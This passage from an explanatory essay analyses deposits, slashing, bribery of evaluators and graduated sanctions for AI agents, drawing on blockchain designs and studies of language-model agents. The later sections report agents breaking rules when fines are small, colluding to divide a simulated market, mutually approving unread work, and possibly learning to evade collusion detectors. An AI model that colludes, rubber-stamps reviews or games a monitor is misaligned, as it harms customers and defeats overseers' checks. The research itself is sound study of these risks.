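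In the second setting, honest validators stay online but messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. If two groups of honest validators cannot communicate with each other, an attacker with a third of the stake can get each group to approve a different history. By the time the groups compare their histories, the attacker may have withdrawn and sold its stake.

Slashing can work if honest validators stay online and there is a known limit on how long messages take. For this setting, Budish and colleagues designed a blockchain that can punish any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake. Its design assumes that messages normally take seconds or less but may take days or weeks during an attack. The validators must receive evidence that identifies the culprits before the culprits can cash out, and must then agree on who has lost what.

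These theorems concern blockchains, and the weather company could avoid most of the difficulty by having a bank hold the deposit. The bank would still need to hold the money long enough for faults to be discovered, since a wind speed error may go unnoticed until the first windy day. Suppose p is 50% with a 30-day challenge period, but only half of the faults that lead to forfeiture are discovered in the first seven days. If the company returned deposits after seven days, p would fall to 25% and the deposit needed would rise from $20,833 to 10,000/0.23 = $43,478.

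### When somebody has to judge

Most bad work by AI agents comes with no proof that it is bad, so somebody has to decide whether code is badly designed, a review was careless or a forecast was reasonable. Forta, a network of bots that look for threats on blockchains, lists offences such as a bot failing to send the alerts it advertises. According to Forta, an operator can lose up to 90% of its stake for the most serious misconduct and up to 15% for lesser offences, where a committee carries out the penalty.

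ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for paying agents, gives a single evaluator the final decision on each job. The draft warns that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and advises using reputation or staking for valuable jobs.

A corrupt evaluator makes misconduct safer. Suppose the evaluator would normally punish half of all misconduct, but takes a bribe to overlook it in 60% of cases. The chance of forfeiture falls from 50% to 20%, and the deposit needed rises to 10,000/0.18 = $55,556. A larger deposit doesn't fully solve the problem, because an owner with more to lose can offer a larger bribe. If $5,000 is always enough to bribe the evaluator, no deposit above $5,000 adds any deterrence.

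The evaluator can post a deposit too. Suppose a coder's owner stands to lose $20,833 and would pay the evaluator up to that amount for a false acquittal. If somebody discovers one false ruling in four, the evaluator's deposit must be at least 20,833/0.25 ≈ $83,333 for it to refuse the bribe. But then somebody must judge the evaluator, and the owner might bribe that judge instead. The chain of judges has to end with evidence that anyone can check, or with a person or court that has more to lose than the bribe is worth.

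A participant in Ethereum's public discussion of the draft proposes a panel of three reviewers, two of whom must agree to decide a dispute. Whether the panel is harder to corrupt than a single reviewer depends on its members. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting a bribe, independently of the others, the chance that at least two accept is 10.4%. If each has a 60% chance, it is 64.8%, slightly worse than with a single reviewer. If all three run on the same model, they may well respond to the bribe in the same way, which would make the panel little better than one reviewer. The same concern would apply to the councils that *ERC-8033* (Parikh and Ross, 2025) proposes, in which several agents each put down a stake and answer the same question.

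### A bribe that may cost nothing

Many blockchain projects settle questions of judgement by a vote and pay the voters who side with the majority. In theory, voters who cannot consult one another will tend to choose the true answer because they expect others to choose it. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described the P + ε attack, a bribe that can defeat such a vote. P is the normal payment and ε is a very small extra amount.

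Suppose eleven evaluators vote on whether the coder's release was faulty. Each gets $100 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The coder's owner promises $101 to anyone who votes "acceptable" and is in the minority.

| An evaluator's vote | Majority votes "faulty" | Majority votes "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | $100 | $0 |
| "Acceptable", without the bribe | $0 | $100 |
| "Acceptable", with the bribe | $101 | $100 |

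With the bribe on offer, an evaluator earns more by voting "acceptable", whatever the others do. If all eleven evaluators follow their interests, they all vote "acceptable", so nobody is in the minority and the owner pays nothing. The owner only has to show that it could pay, for example by locking the money in a smart contract. At most five of the eleven can be in the minority, so $505 is enough.

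Deposits do little to stop this attack. Suppose each evaluator also loses a $1,000 deposit for voting with the minority. The owner must now promise each evaluator $1,101 and show that it has $5,505, but it still pays nothing if the bribe works. Any honest evaluator that voted "faulty" would then lose its deposit, because the penalty applies to everyone in the minority, even when the majority is wrong.

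The deposit is a much better defence when the evidence doesn't depend on the vote. a16z crypto applies the attack to validators that might sign two conflicting decisions. Some blockchains don't slash validators, and rely instead on the threat that a successful attack would make everyone's tokens worthless. Honest validators would then lose as much as corrupt ones, so a validator that expects the attack to succeed will accept any bribe above zero. With slashing, the two signatures prove which validators took the bribe, and only those validators lose their deposits. If the attacker needs 100 validators with $20,000 staked each, it has to offer them at least $2 million in total. The attack is still worthwhile if the attacker can steal more than that.

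### Individual and shared deposits

The weather company may know that a release failed without knowing which agent was responsible. To cover such cases, it could require a deposit from each of the four owners and slash all four deposits after any serious failure. Each owner would then have a reason to watch the others and to refuse to work with a careless one.

The drawback is that honest owners pay for other people's mistakes. Suppose the other three agents together cause a forfeiture in 14% of jobs, independently of what the coder does. The coder's owner then has a 57% chance of losing its deposit if it cheats (1 − 0.5 × 0.86) and a 15.7% chance if it is honest (1 − 0.98 × 0.86). An honest owner's chance would be 2% if each owner answered only for its own agent.

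| | Individual deposits | Shared deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit needed from the coder's owner | $20,833 | $24,225 |
| Honest owner's average loss | $417 | $3,808 |

With shared deposits, the deposit is only a sixth larger, but an honest owner's average loss is about nine times as large. Shared deposits are therefore hard to justify if the company can identify the responsible agent with reasonable accuracy. They make more sense when several agents could each have prevented the failure and the company cannot tell from the logs which one was responsible.

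Borrowing its stake from investors lets a small operator take on work it could not otherwise afford, but some of the loss then falls on people who did not do the work. On Forta, delegators, who add their own money to an operator's pool, also lose an amount equal to 30% of what the operator loses. Polkadot plans to stop slashing such backers and take only the validator's own stake. That puts the loss on the party that runs the machine, but leaves less money at risk for the same misconduct.

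### Ethereum's correlation penalty

Each Ethereum validator puts up its own deposit, but its penalty depends on how many others offend at about the same time. Slashing first takes a small fixed share of the validator's stake. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, the Electra upgrade cut that share from 1/32 to 1/4096, or from 1 ether to about 0.008 ether on a stake of 32. The validator also pays small penalties for not voting during the roughly 36 days it waits to leave. Eth2book puts these at up to 0.08 ether, assuming 500,000 validators.

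The larger penalty comes halfway through the wait. Ethereum adds up all the stake belonging to validators that it slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. If that is a fraction f of the total stake, a validator with stake B loses

B × min(1, 3f).

Ethereum's specification still uses this rule, with the multiplier of three, and Electra changed only how the software calculates the penalty. Before Electra, the software rounded the penalty down to a whole number of ether, so a validator that offended alone usually paid nothing at this stage, whereas now it pays a tiny amount.

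| Share of all stake slashed in the period | Share of each offender's stake lost | Loss on a stake of 32 ether |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ether |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 ether |
| 20% | 60% | 19.2 ether |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 ether |

The rule fits the danger Ethereum faces. One validator that signs twice can do little harm. Finalising two conflicting histories takes at least a third of the stake, and everyone involved then loses their whole stake. Dividing a large stake among many identities doesn't help an attacker, because the penalty is calculated from the total stake involved. But the heaviest penalties are largely untested. According to eth2book, no validator paid a correlation penalty above zero while Ethereum was raising the multiplier from one to three.

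The rule fits AI agents less well, because they can make the same mistake at the same time without conspiring. Suppose 1,000 coding agents on an open network each have a $20,000 deposit, and 300 of them run on the same model. An update causes that model to misread a common data format, and all 300 deliver faulty code in the same week. The correlation penalty is 3 × 30% = 90%, so each of their owners loses $18,000. An owner that deliberately cheats alone loses 3 × 0.1% = 0.3%, or $60, which will not deter cheating that earns $10,000. The model's developer, which could have prevented all 300 failures, loses nothing.

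A network of AI agents would therefore need a substantial penalty for single offences, with at most a moderate increase for simultaneous ones. The increase would give owners a reason to choose less common models, which should make correlated failures smaller. But owners often cannot find out which models their competitors use.

If failures that come from a shared model were excused, the owners of colluding copies could blame the model. Colluding agents can also avoid the correlation penalty by taking turns. An attack on Ethereum requires validators with a third of the stake to act together, but a coder and a reviewer can trade favours for months, with their offences too far apart to count as correlated.

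### Where the money goes

The destination of a forfeited deposit affects who has a reason to make accusations, true or false.

| Destination | Who gains from a false accusation | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt | Other holders of the token, slightly | Nothing |
| A common fund | Whoever benefits from the fund, slightly | Nothing, unless the fund pays claims |
| The victim | The supposed victim | Some or all of its loss |
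| The accuser | The accuser | Nothing, unless it is also the accuser |

Burning the forfeited deposit is the safest choice if false accusations are the main worry. Burning also benefits other token holders, because each remaining token is a larger share of the total. Polkadot has paid forfeited money into a common fund since March 2026.

Paying the accuser encourages people to look for misconduct, which can take a lot of work. Ethereum keeps this reward small, and Rated explains that a large one would encourage false reports. That concern seems greater for judgements about quality than for double signatures, which nobody can forge without the validator's key. A large reward also weakens the penalty, even when the evidence is perfect, because an owner that expects an accusation can report itself first under a different name and collect the reward. If the reward were half the deposit, the owner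 would recover half, and the deposit would have to double from $20,833 to $41,667 to have the same effect.

Paying the accuser also requires knowing who found the evidence. Ethereum's software has a separate reward for the person who discovers an offence, but eth2book says it is not used because the validator that adds the report to the blockchain could easily claim the discovery as its own. That validator currently receives the whole reward.

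Participants in the 2026 discussion of ERC-8183 disagree about whether to burn a provider's forfeited bond or pay it to the harmed client. According to Moonbeam, they broadly accept that providers should post bonds, but the designs under discussion burn those that are forfeited. Moonbeam, which hopes to sell guarantees for these jobs, wants the money to go to the client, up to the amount of damage that a ruling has established. It argues that clients would then be willing to hire strangers, because they could rely on the guarantee instead of the provider's reputation. The cap would prevent clients from profiting when a job goes wrong.

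The cap can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the coder's owner gains $10,000 by cutting corners and the client's established loss is only $5,000. If the contract takes $5,000 and returns the rest of the deposit, an owner that loses the $5,000 half the time still gains $7,500 on average. The contract could instead take the whole $20,833 deposit, pay the client $5,000, refund $200 to whoever ran the test that revealed the fault, and burn the remaining $15,633. The client would be no better off from a false claim than from a true one, and the owner would still face the full penalty. When the loss is larger than the deposit, as with the building firms' $100,000, the victim must still seek the rest from the owner by other means.

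A client can still invent the damage even if the payment is capped. On Yellow Network, which connects trading applications, an adjudicator decides who receives the forfeited money but cannot choose itself, according to Yellow Network's *Slashing*. ERC-8183 has no equivalent rule for its core payments. If a client acting as its own evaluator also decided what happened to the deposit, it could reject good work and collect both the deposit and its refund.

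Ethereum's draft sets no rule for deposits, but a client can attach a hook, an extra smart contract that runs before and after most steps of a job, to hold one. The refund after a missed deadline bypasses the hook so that a faulty hook cannot trap the client's money. A hook that holds the provider's deposit therefore needs its own rule for returning it if the evaluator never responds. Because the client chooses the hook, the provider should read its code before depositing any money.

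Another proposal, from a participant in the discussion on Ethereum's forum, is that evaluators should post stakes too. If an evaluator's own network slashed it for a bad verdict, the injured party could cite the slashing as evidence in a claim for compensation. This would make evaluators easier to hold to account, but it depends on the network that judges them being more reliable than they are.

### EigenLayer and Olas

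EigenLayer lets people who have staked ether on Ethereum use the same ether to back other services. It also accepts other tokens. Stakers entrust their money to operators, who run the services' software. According to EigenCloud, the platform that includes EigenLayer, a service can slash an operator for any reason, even without evidence that a smart contract could check. Operators and stakers have to study each service's conditions before they commit any money.

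An operator could be tempted to back many services with the same deposit. If a $20,833 deposit covered ten jobs and the operator could gain $10,000 by cheating on each, it could make $100,000 while risking only $20,833. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains that EigenLayer addresses this by having operators set aside a separate part of the stake for each service, which no other service can slash. But Ethereum can still slash ether that also backs a service. In an example from the security firm Sigma Prime, a staker has 32 ether, a service slashes half of it and Ethereum takes 16 ether. The staker is left with 8, which is half of the 16 that Ethereum did not take.

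After a slash, EigenLayer holds the money for seven days, then burns it or sends it to a recipient that the service named at the start and cannot change. EigenLayer cannot yet redirect slashed ether that was staked directly on Ethereum, and that ether stays locked permanently. A service that wants to compensate victims therefore has to use other tokens.

According to EigenCloud's *Redistribution*, paying slashed stake to a recipient creates an incentive to slash. An attacker who controlled both a service's power to slash and the recipient's account could take all the stake set aside for that service. A dishonest service could also collude with an operator to take the stakers' money. EigenCloud advises services to add delays and vetoes, but leaves the design to them. For a staker, q therefore depends on how well each service protects its keys and handles disputes, and on how honest the operator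 is.

Olas is a network that rewards developers and operators of agents. *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent*, by Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues, describes two deposits: a bond from the agent's operator, which the network can slash, and a deposit from the service's owner, which it cannot. Agents must stay active to keep their stake and earn rewards. Activity can mean a minimum number of blockchain transactions, which a program can count easily. The count does not show whether the transactions were useful, so the scheme is much better at detecting idle agents than careless ones.

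Olas' more recent guidance, *Get agents reliably doing work for your organization*, explains how to reward agents that meet set targets and does not mention slashing. Under that arrangement, an agent that misses its target simply earns less. A customer that wants deposits at risk would have to check each contract's terms. It should also choose the targets carefully, since nobody can change them once the contract is running.

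The software that holds the money can also fail. Code4rena's *Olas Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) lists 11 high-severity and 12 medium-severity vulnerabilities that outside researchers found in Olas's smart contracts in early 2026. If a fault of this kind let an attacker take deposits, honest and dishonest owners would both lose their money. The risk therefore makes deposits more expensive without making them a better deterrent.

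## Whether penalties and rewards for reporting change what AI agents do

An AI agent owns nothing, so it cannot lose a deposit, and the risk of its owner losing one may not influence it. A penalty could still affect what the agent does in three ways. The owner might choose a better agent to avoid losing money. The agent might take the penalty into account if its input describes it. Or a developer might train the model with the penalty as part of its reward.

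### The owner's choice of agent

AI agents differ in how often they follow rules, so an owner can choose a better one. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Each model made the choice 25 times under each set of conditions. When the rule was stated as a command and carried a small fine, five models complied every time, while Gemini 3 Flash complied 34% of the time.

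When the fine was small, an owner who cared only about money would have done better with Gemini than with the five obedient models. Breaking the rule saved $2,400 on each purchase, the fine was also $2,400, and the instructions described an audit as unlikely. With the large fine of $7,200, obeying was cheaper if the chance of being fined was above one in three. The owner's choice therefore depends on whether the saving from breaking the rule is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined, the same comparison used for the size of a deposit.

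Owners would also have to test the models themselves, because neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. Okamoto and colleagues report average compliance rates from 43.5% to 89.5%. This range is hard to interpret because the instructions in a third of the conditions said the rule was not mandatory, so a model that chose an uncertified supplier broke no rule. They also did not study owners, so the claim that fines would make owners switch models remains a plausible assumption.

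### Agents that read about a fine

When the instructions gave the rule as a command without mentioning a penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding the small fine lowered compliance in seven models and raised it in none. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 and from 83% to 62% for GLM 4.7 Flash. The other four drops were 12 percentage points or less and could easily be due to chance. With the large fine, Gemini again complied every time.

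Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for being late. But there is a simpler explanation for the models' behaviour. The sentence that gave the small fine also described an audit as unlikely, which implied that enforcement was weak. An experiment that stated the fine without mentioning the likelihood of an audit could distinguish between the two explanations.

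News of actual enforcement had a large effect. With the small fine and a more neutrally worded rule, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, and 92% after reading that another company had been fined. Similarly, DeepMind's prover-mu decided that a threat was a bluff after seeing others break the rule unpunished. But other pressures can outweigh a penalty. When the person asking mentioned an urgent deadline, every model complied 9% of the time or less under the same rule and fine.

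### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether sanctions stop language models from colluding. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sold products A and B over many rounds, and each could make one product more cheaply than its rival. The firms could not send messages, but they saw past quantities and prices and kept notes for themselves.

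In the earlier experiment that this one replicates, the price of each product is $100 minus half the number of units on sale. Suppose the first firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its best quantities given what the other produces, each makes both products. They earn more if the first makes only A and the second makes only B.

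| | Competing | Dividing the market |
|---|---|---|
| Units of A from the first firm | 46.7 | 60 |
| Units of A from the second firm | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of A | $63.33 | $70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how much more each product's sales are concentrated in one firm, and how much more each firm specialises in one product, than if the firms competed. They measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example, competing firms have 64% and 36% of the sales of A, which gives 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54. If they divide the market, one firm has all the sales of A and the sum is 1. This is 86% higher, and any increase above 80% counts as severe.

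The experiment had 90 runs in each of three conditions: no rules, a written prohibition in the firms' instructions, and a system of enforced sanctions. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs.

Under the sanctions, a program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' quantities. It first issued a warning with no fine. If the signs continued, a firm faced fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary ban from the market. A firm could regain good standing by diversifying its output.

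In the example, each firm earns an extra $356 per round by dividing the market. The lowest fine would be 35% of $1,800, or $630, so it would deter a firm that expected to pay it in more than 56% of rounds. The highest fine would deter a firm that expected to pay it in 20% of rounds.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
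| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made little difference on average. It lowered Grok's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. The sanctions lowered the score in all six pairs. If they had no effect, all six scores would move in the same direction only about one time in 32. The researchers also fixed the sanctions before these runs, so they did not choose them to fit the results.

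The threat of sanctions alone rarely kept the firms from being sanctioned. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The firms seem to have responded mostly to sanctions they had already received. A firm that can make a large gain in one round and then leave would have no chance to learn from earlier sanctions.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Nobody lost real money, and the fines reached the models only as text and lower simulated profits. The sanctioned firms also received a notice every round with their current status, the kinds of behaviour under review and advice to diversify. Firms given only the written prohibition received no such notices. Giving another group the same notices without fines would show whether the fines themselves made a difference.

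The collusion score can also miss harm to customers. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of A and 30 of B. Both products then cost $70, as in the divided market, and each firm earns $1,500 instead of $1,444. But neither product is concentrated in one firm and neither firm specialises, so the score is 0. The program that issued sanctions also checked for firms whose quantities stayed too similar, so it might have caught this. Total profits fell by 16% under the sanctions, but the fines account for part of that fall, so the figure does not show how much customers gained.

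An outside program imposed these penalties. Agents seem to be worse at punishing one another. In public goods games, players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund that benefits everyone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that letting players pay to punish others did not increase cooperation among language models, although it does among people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model tested rewarded more often than it punished. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports that groups of agents that wrote their own rules were also reluctant to include penalties for members. So a company should not rely on its agents to discipline one another.

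### Agents that already collude

Penalties may work less well once agents have a habit of colluding. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two agents check each other's work. A rule forbade them to accept work without reading the complete log, but their messages were too short to include a complete log. Each correct verdict earned 10 points, so accepting usually earned points. An episode counted as collusion if both agents accepted anyway. After collusion had formed, Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models, then continued each history under different conditions.

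| Share of later episodes with collusion | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards end, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards end, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

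The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but it was weak. It only cancelled the 10 points for accepting good work, so an agent gained nothing by rejecting that work. The message clearly affected GPT-6-Luna, which suggests that some models respond more to an explanation than to a lower score.

Replacing one agent did not stop the collusion while the rewards continued. Collusion formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs when one colluder stayed, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. The best remedy was to let the agents send complete logs, after which they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

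This is a single game by one researcher, and accepting a summary is a reasonable response to a rule that nobody can follow. The result is still a useful warning for the weather company. If the reviewer approves code without reading it because the releases don't fit in its context window, the company should ask for shorter releases before imposing fines.

### Training on the penalty

A penalty in training makes the penalised behaviour less likely, even if the agent owns nothing and doesn't understand the rule. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which programs that set prices learned to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which means they learned by trial and error how much each action tends to earn. When the researchers subtracted points for prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew.

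These programs are much simpler than language models. A penalty of this kind also discourages a seller from being the first to raise its price, but it would not penalize sellers that already charge the same high price, because they would all be at the average. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training language models on the sanctions from their market but have not tried it.

The main danger is that a model learns to avoid detection instead of misconduct. If the penalty depends on specialisation, a model could find by trial and error that making 30 units of each product keeps prices high without a fine. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could also randomise their behaviour or rotate between collusive patterns. A developer could check for this by measuring what customers pay, or by using a second detector that was kept out of training. If the first detector finds less collusion but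 prices stay high, the model has probably learned to evade it.

### Small penalties first

A graduated sanction starts small and grows with each repeat offence. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recommended these sanctions for communities that share a resource, such as a fishery. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains that they suit situations where monitoring is error-prone, because an early penalty warns the offender without ending cooperation. In an example in *From Firms to Computation* (2025), the penalty rises with a count of past offences, which can fall again over time.

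Suppose an evaluator wrongly finds misconduct in 2% of an honest coder's jobs and correctly finds it in 50% of a dishonest coder's jobs. Over ten jobs, the two owners have these chances of losing their deposits:

| Deposit lost after | Honest owner | Dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|
| One finding of misconduct | 18% | 99.9% |
| Three findings of misconduct | 0.1% | 95% |

Waiting for a third finding protects the honest owner almost completely and still catches most dishonest owners, but only if the evaluator's mistakes are independent. If the evaluator is biased against something in the coder's style, it may make the same mistake three times. Findings should also be counted per owner, because an agent can return under a new identity.

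Some agents will not respond to warnings, for example because they remember nothing between tasks. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes moving from warnings to limits on how fast an agent can act, then to suspension and a ban. These restrictions contain the damage even if they do not deter the agent, and they alert its operator to the problem.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI agents, with smaller benefits for those that confess later.

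Suppose the weather team's coder and reviewer collude, and each acts in its owner's financial interest. Collusion earns each owner $4,000 a month. The company has a one-in-five chance of discovering it, in which case each owner returns that month's gain and pays a $6,000 fine. If both agents stay silent, each owner can expect 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 6,000 = $2,000. The owner of the first agent to confess returns the gain but pays no fine. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what the reviewer's owner can expect.

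| The reviewer | If the coder stays silent | If the coder confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $2,000 | −$6,000 |
| Confesses, for immunity only | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Confesses, for immunity and a $3,000 reward | $3,000 | −$1,500 |

With immunity alone, the reviewer does better to stay silent as long as it expects the coder to stay silent too. With the reward, it does better to confess no matter what the coder does. The same is true for the coder, so the agreement breaks down. The company can pay the reward out of the other owner's fine.

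The reward must be larger if the agents expect to collude for a long time. If the arrangement continues each month until the company discovers it, silence is worth $2,000/0.2 = $10,000 in total. A reward above $10,000 would break the agreement, but it would also exceed the $6,000 fine. The two owners could then collude on purpose, have one agent confess, and share the difference. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might even take turns to confess. Doubling the fine to $12,000 reduces the value of silence to $800 a month, or $4,000 in total. A $4,500 reward is then enough to break the agreement, and a staged confession loses money.

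Idowu and colleagues' analysis is conceptual and did not test whether language models would confess for a reward. Agents may also fail to recognise that they are colluding, particularly if they have only matched each other's prices. However, 24 of DeepMind's agents objected to cheating even though they were offered no reward for doing so, while some of OpenAI's did not alert a human because they saw no way to do so. A company should probably give agents a way to report before it considers rewarding them for it.

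### False reports

A reward for confessing to collusion also gives an agent a reason to falsely accuse an honest partner. Suppose the coder and reviewer have never colluded, but the company would believe a false accusation 30% of the time. With a $4,500 reward, a false report earns the reviewer's owner $1,350 on average and costs nothing. The innocent coder's owner faces a 30% chance of a $12,000 fine.

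*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that whoever reports collusion should put down a deposit and lose it if the report is malicious. With a $2,000 deposit, the false report would lose $50 on average (0.3 × 4,500 − 0.7 × 2,000). But the deposit also discourages true reports if the company sometimes rejects them. If it accepts nine true reports in ten, a true report earns $3,850 on average, less than the $4,000 from staying silent. The company would have to raise the reward to about $4,800 and the deposit to $2,100 to encourage only true reports.

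The proposal also keeps the reporter anonymous to prevent retaliation. Its system can confirm that a report came from a member of a group without revealing which one. That could help in a large group, but if only the coder and the reviewer knew about their deal, the coder would know that the reviewer had reported it.

Sellers that keep prices high without ever making an agreement have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule for such sellers that Banerjee proposed in 2023. Under this rule, the market's operator protects the first seller to cut its price. Suppose one of the three providers that charge $500 to check the wind speed conversion cuts its price to $499, and the others retaliate by cutting theirs to $200, their cost. The operator then pays the first provider $100 for each later job, which was its average profit per job before the cut, until the retaliation ends. Because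 retaliation no longer hurts the first provider to cut its price, each provider has a reason to be first. In theory, prices fall without the operator paying anything, but the operator would have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, which also brings prices down towards $200.
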